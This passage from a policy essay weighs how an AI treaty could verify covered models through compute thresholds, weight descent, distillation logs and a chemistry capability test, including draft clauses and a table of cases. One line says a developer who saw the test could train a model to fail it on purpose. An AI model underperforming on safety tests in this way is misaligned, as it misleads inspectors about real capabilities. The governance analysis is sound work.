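Even when inspectors know about a model, its developer may refuse to let them examine it closely. Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was accelerating its research, but METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and described in general terms what it had to leave out. Anthropic had invited METR, though, and a Chinese inspector who asked for Claude's weights, or an American who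 asked for DeepSeek's newest model, would presumably get much less.

The chemistry test is sensitive as well. A developer who saw the questions could train a model to fail them, and a good set of questions about toxic agents might help someone make one. Inspectors could run the test on the developer's machines, with both sides supervising, and take away only the score. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, promises to go further by embedding outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If that works, governments would have an arrangement to copy, though a treaty party, unlike a company, wouldn't choose who inspects it.

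### Letting tests decide and other evidence choose what to test

Test scores answer the question the parties care about, but they don't tell inspectors which models to test. Compute and ancestry do that better. The author group behind *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees compute thresholds as most useful for an initial selection of models that need evaluation. The EU's act already works roughly this way, with a presumption based on compute that evidence about capability can rebut. A treaty could add descent and outputs:

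> 1. Each state shall declare every model whose developer used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, every model that descends by weights from a covered model, and every model whose developer knowingly trained it on more than 1,000 answers or grades from a covered model on a listed subject.
> 2. Inspectors shall presume that this agreement covers a declared model.
> 3. The presumption ends if the model scores below 55 on the agreed test.
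> 4. Inspectors may test any other model. This agreement covers it if it scores above 65.

The first paragraph counts only the operations the developer used, not those used to train a parent or teacher model. The table shows which ground would make each model subject to inspection.

| Case | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Weight descent | Answers or grades | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fine-tuned copy | | Yes | | Covered |
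| B. Student from random weights | Yes | | Yes | Covered |
| C. Open-weight model fine-tuned on 10,000 answers | | | Yes | Covered unless it scores below 55 |
| D. Model trained on web text with some of Alder's answers | Yes | | | Covered unless it scores below 55 |
| E. Model that Alder only graded | | | Yes | Covered unless it scores below 55 |
| F. Developer's own smaller student | | | Yes | Covered unless it scores below 55 |
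| G. Student of a student | Yes | | Yes, from Cedar | Covered unless it scores below 55 |
| H. Independent model of equal ability | Yes | | | Covered |

Inspectors reach Birch only through weight descent, because its fine-tuning takes so little compute. They reach cases C, E and F only through the record of Alder's answers and grades, and cases D and H only through compute. They then test these models and release from coverage the ones that turn out to be harmless. Testing is also the only way to cover a small independent model trained efficiently, below 10²⁴ FLOP and without Alder, if inspectors happen to hear of it.

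Covering Case F is worth the extra trouble. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a demonstration by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher model above a compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student model that falls below the threshold. Under this rule, the teacher is a declared model even if it is never released, and the student is declared because its teacher is.

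Under the draft's two lines, a declared model must do clearly badly to leave the treaty, while an undeclared one must do clearly well to enter it. This gives the developer in case C a reason to lie. With a real ability of 62, the model would be covered 99% of the time if its developer declared it, but only 16% if inspectors found it without knowing about Alder. The lower line should therefore also apply to any model that a developer should have declared and didn't, and concealment should carry a separate penalty.

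For each model, states would have to declare the compute used, a hash of the weights, where the owner keeps the weights, the parent and teacher models, the number of answers bought on each listed subject, and the test results. The owner of a covered model would also have to report customers who had obtained more than 1,000 answers on a listed subject, so that inspectors could compare one company's sales with another's declaration. Inspectors could check the compute against chips and data centres, but they could check the teachers only partly, since developers don't always know all their own sources. An honest omission should lead only to a corrected declaration and a test.

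The main drawback is the burden on small developers. Few organisations train models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but anyone can buy 1,000 chemistry answers, and a university group might have to file a declaration for a harmless study aid. A short list of subjects would limit the number of declarations, whereas a list that included "programming" or "biology" would produce more than anyone could read.

### Keeping chips as the regulated object

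Many researchers who want an international treaty would leave most of this out and regulate computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as an indirect but practical substitute for measuring risk. It argues against relying on evaluations because the dangers of advanced models may be unpredictable, and testers can only test for dangers they have thought of. Pachocki similarly concedes that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear in the next generation of models. The white paper would use evaluations to adjust the compute threshold over time.

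This is a good objection to any list of dangerous abilities. The combined rule answers it only in part, because it has inspectors test every large model but then exempts those that score badly on chemistry. A state worried about unknown dangers would want duties that apply to large training runs whatever the test results.

The proposals differ on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set no threshold for training compute, and the other four would prohibit training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP, so the strictest and loosest thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Three of the four with thresholds also limit the speed of a group of chips, and so regulate data centres as well as training. Inspectors can count chips before training begins, and nobody has to hand over weights or answer questions about toxic agents.

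In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such treaties might end, Finke (2026) writes that conditions that track the real risk tend to be harder to verify. Finke would give accuracy more weight than ease of verification. Finke also expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, through better data and algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on detecting large training runs, but even it describes their size as a proxy for danger and says this proxy is unlikely to remain sufficient.

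Distillation is one reason why. The developer in case C uses a single chip, so a limit on large groups of chips has no effect there. According to work by Puri cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lowering the limit far enough to cover that developer would do more harm than good because it would disrupt many ordinary academic and business uses. A compute treaty could still limit what future student models learn by keeping anyone from training a much better teacher than Alder. It would not affect the chemistry that Alder can already teach, and inspectors would need the logs and the tests to address that.
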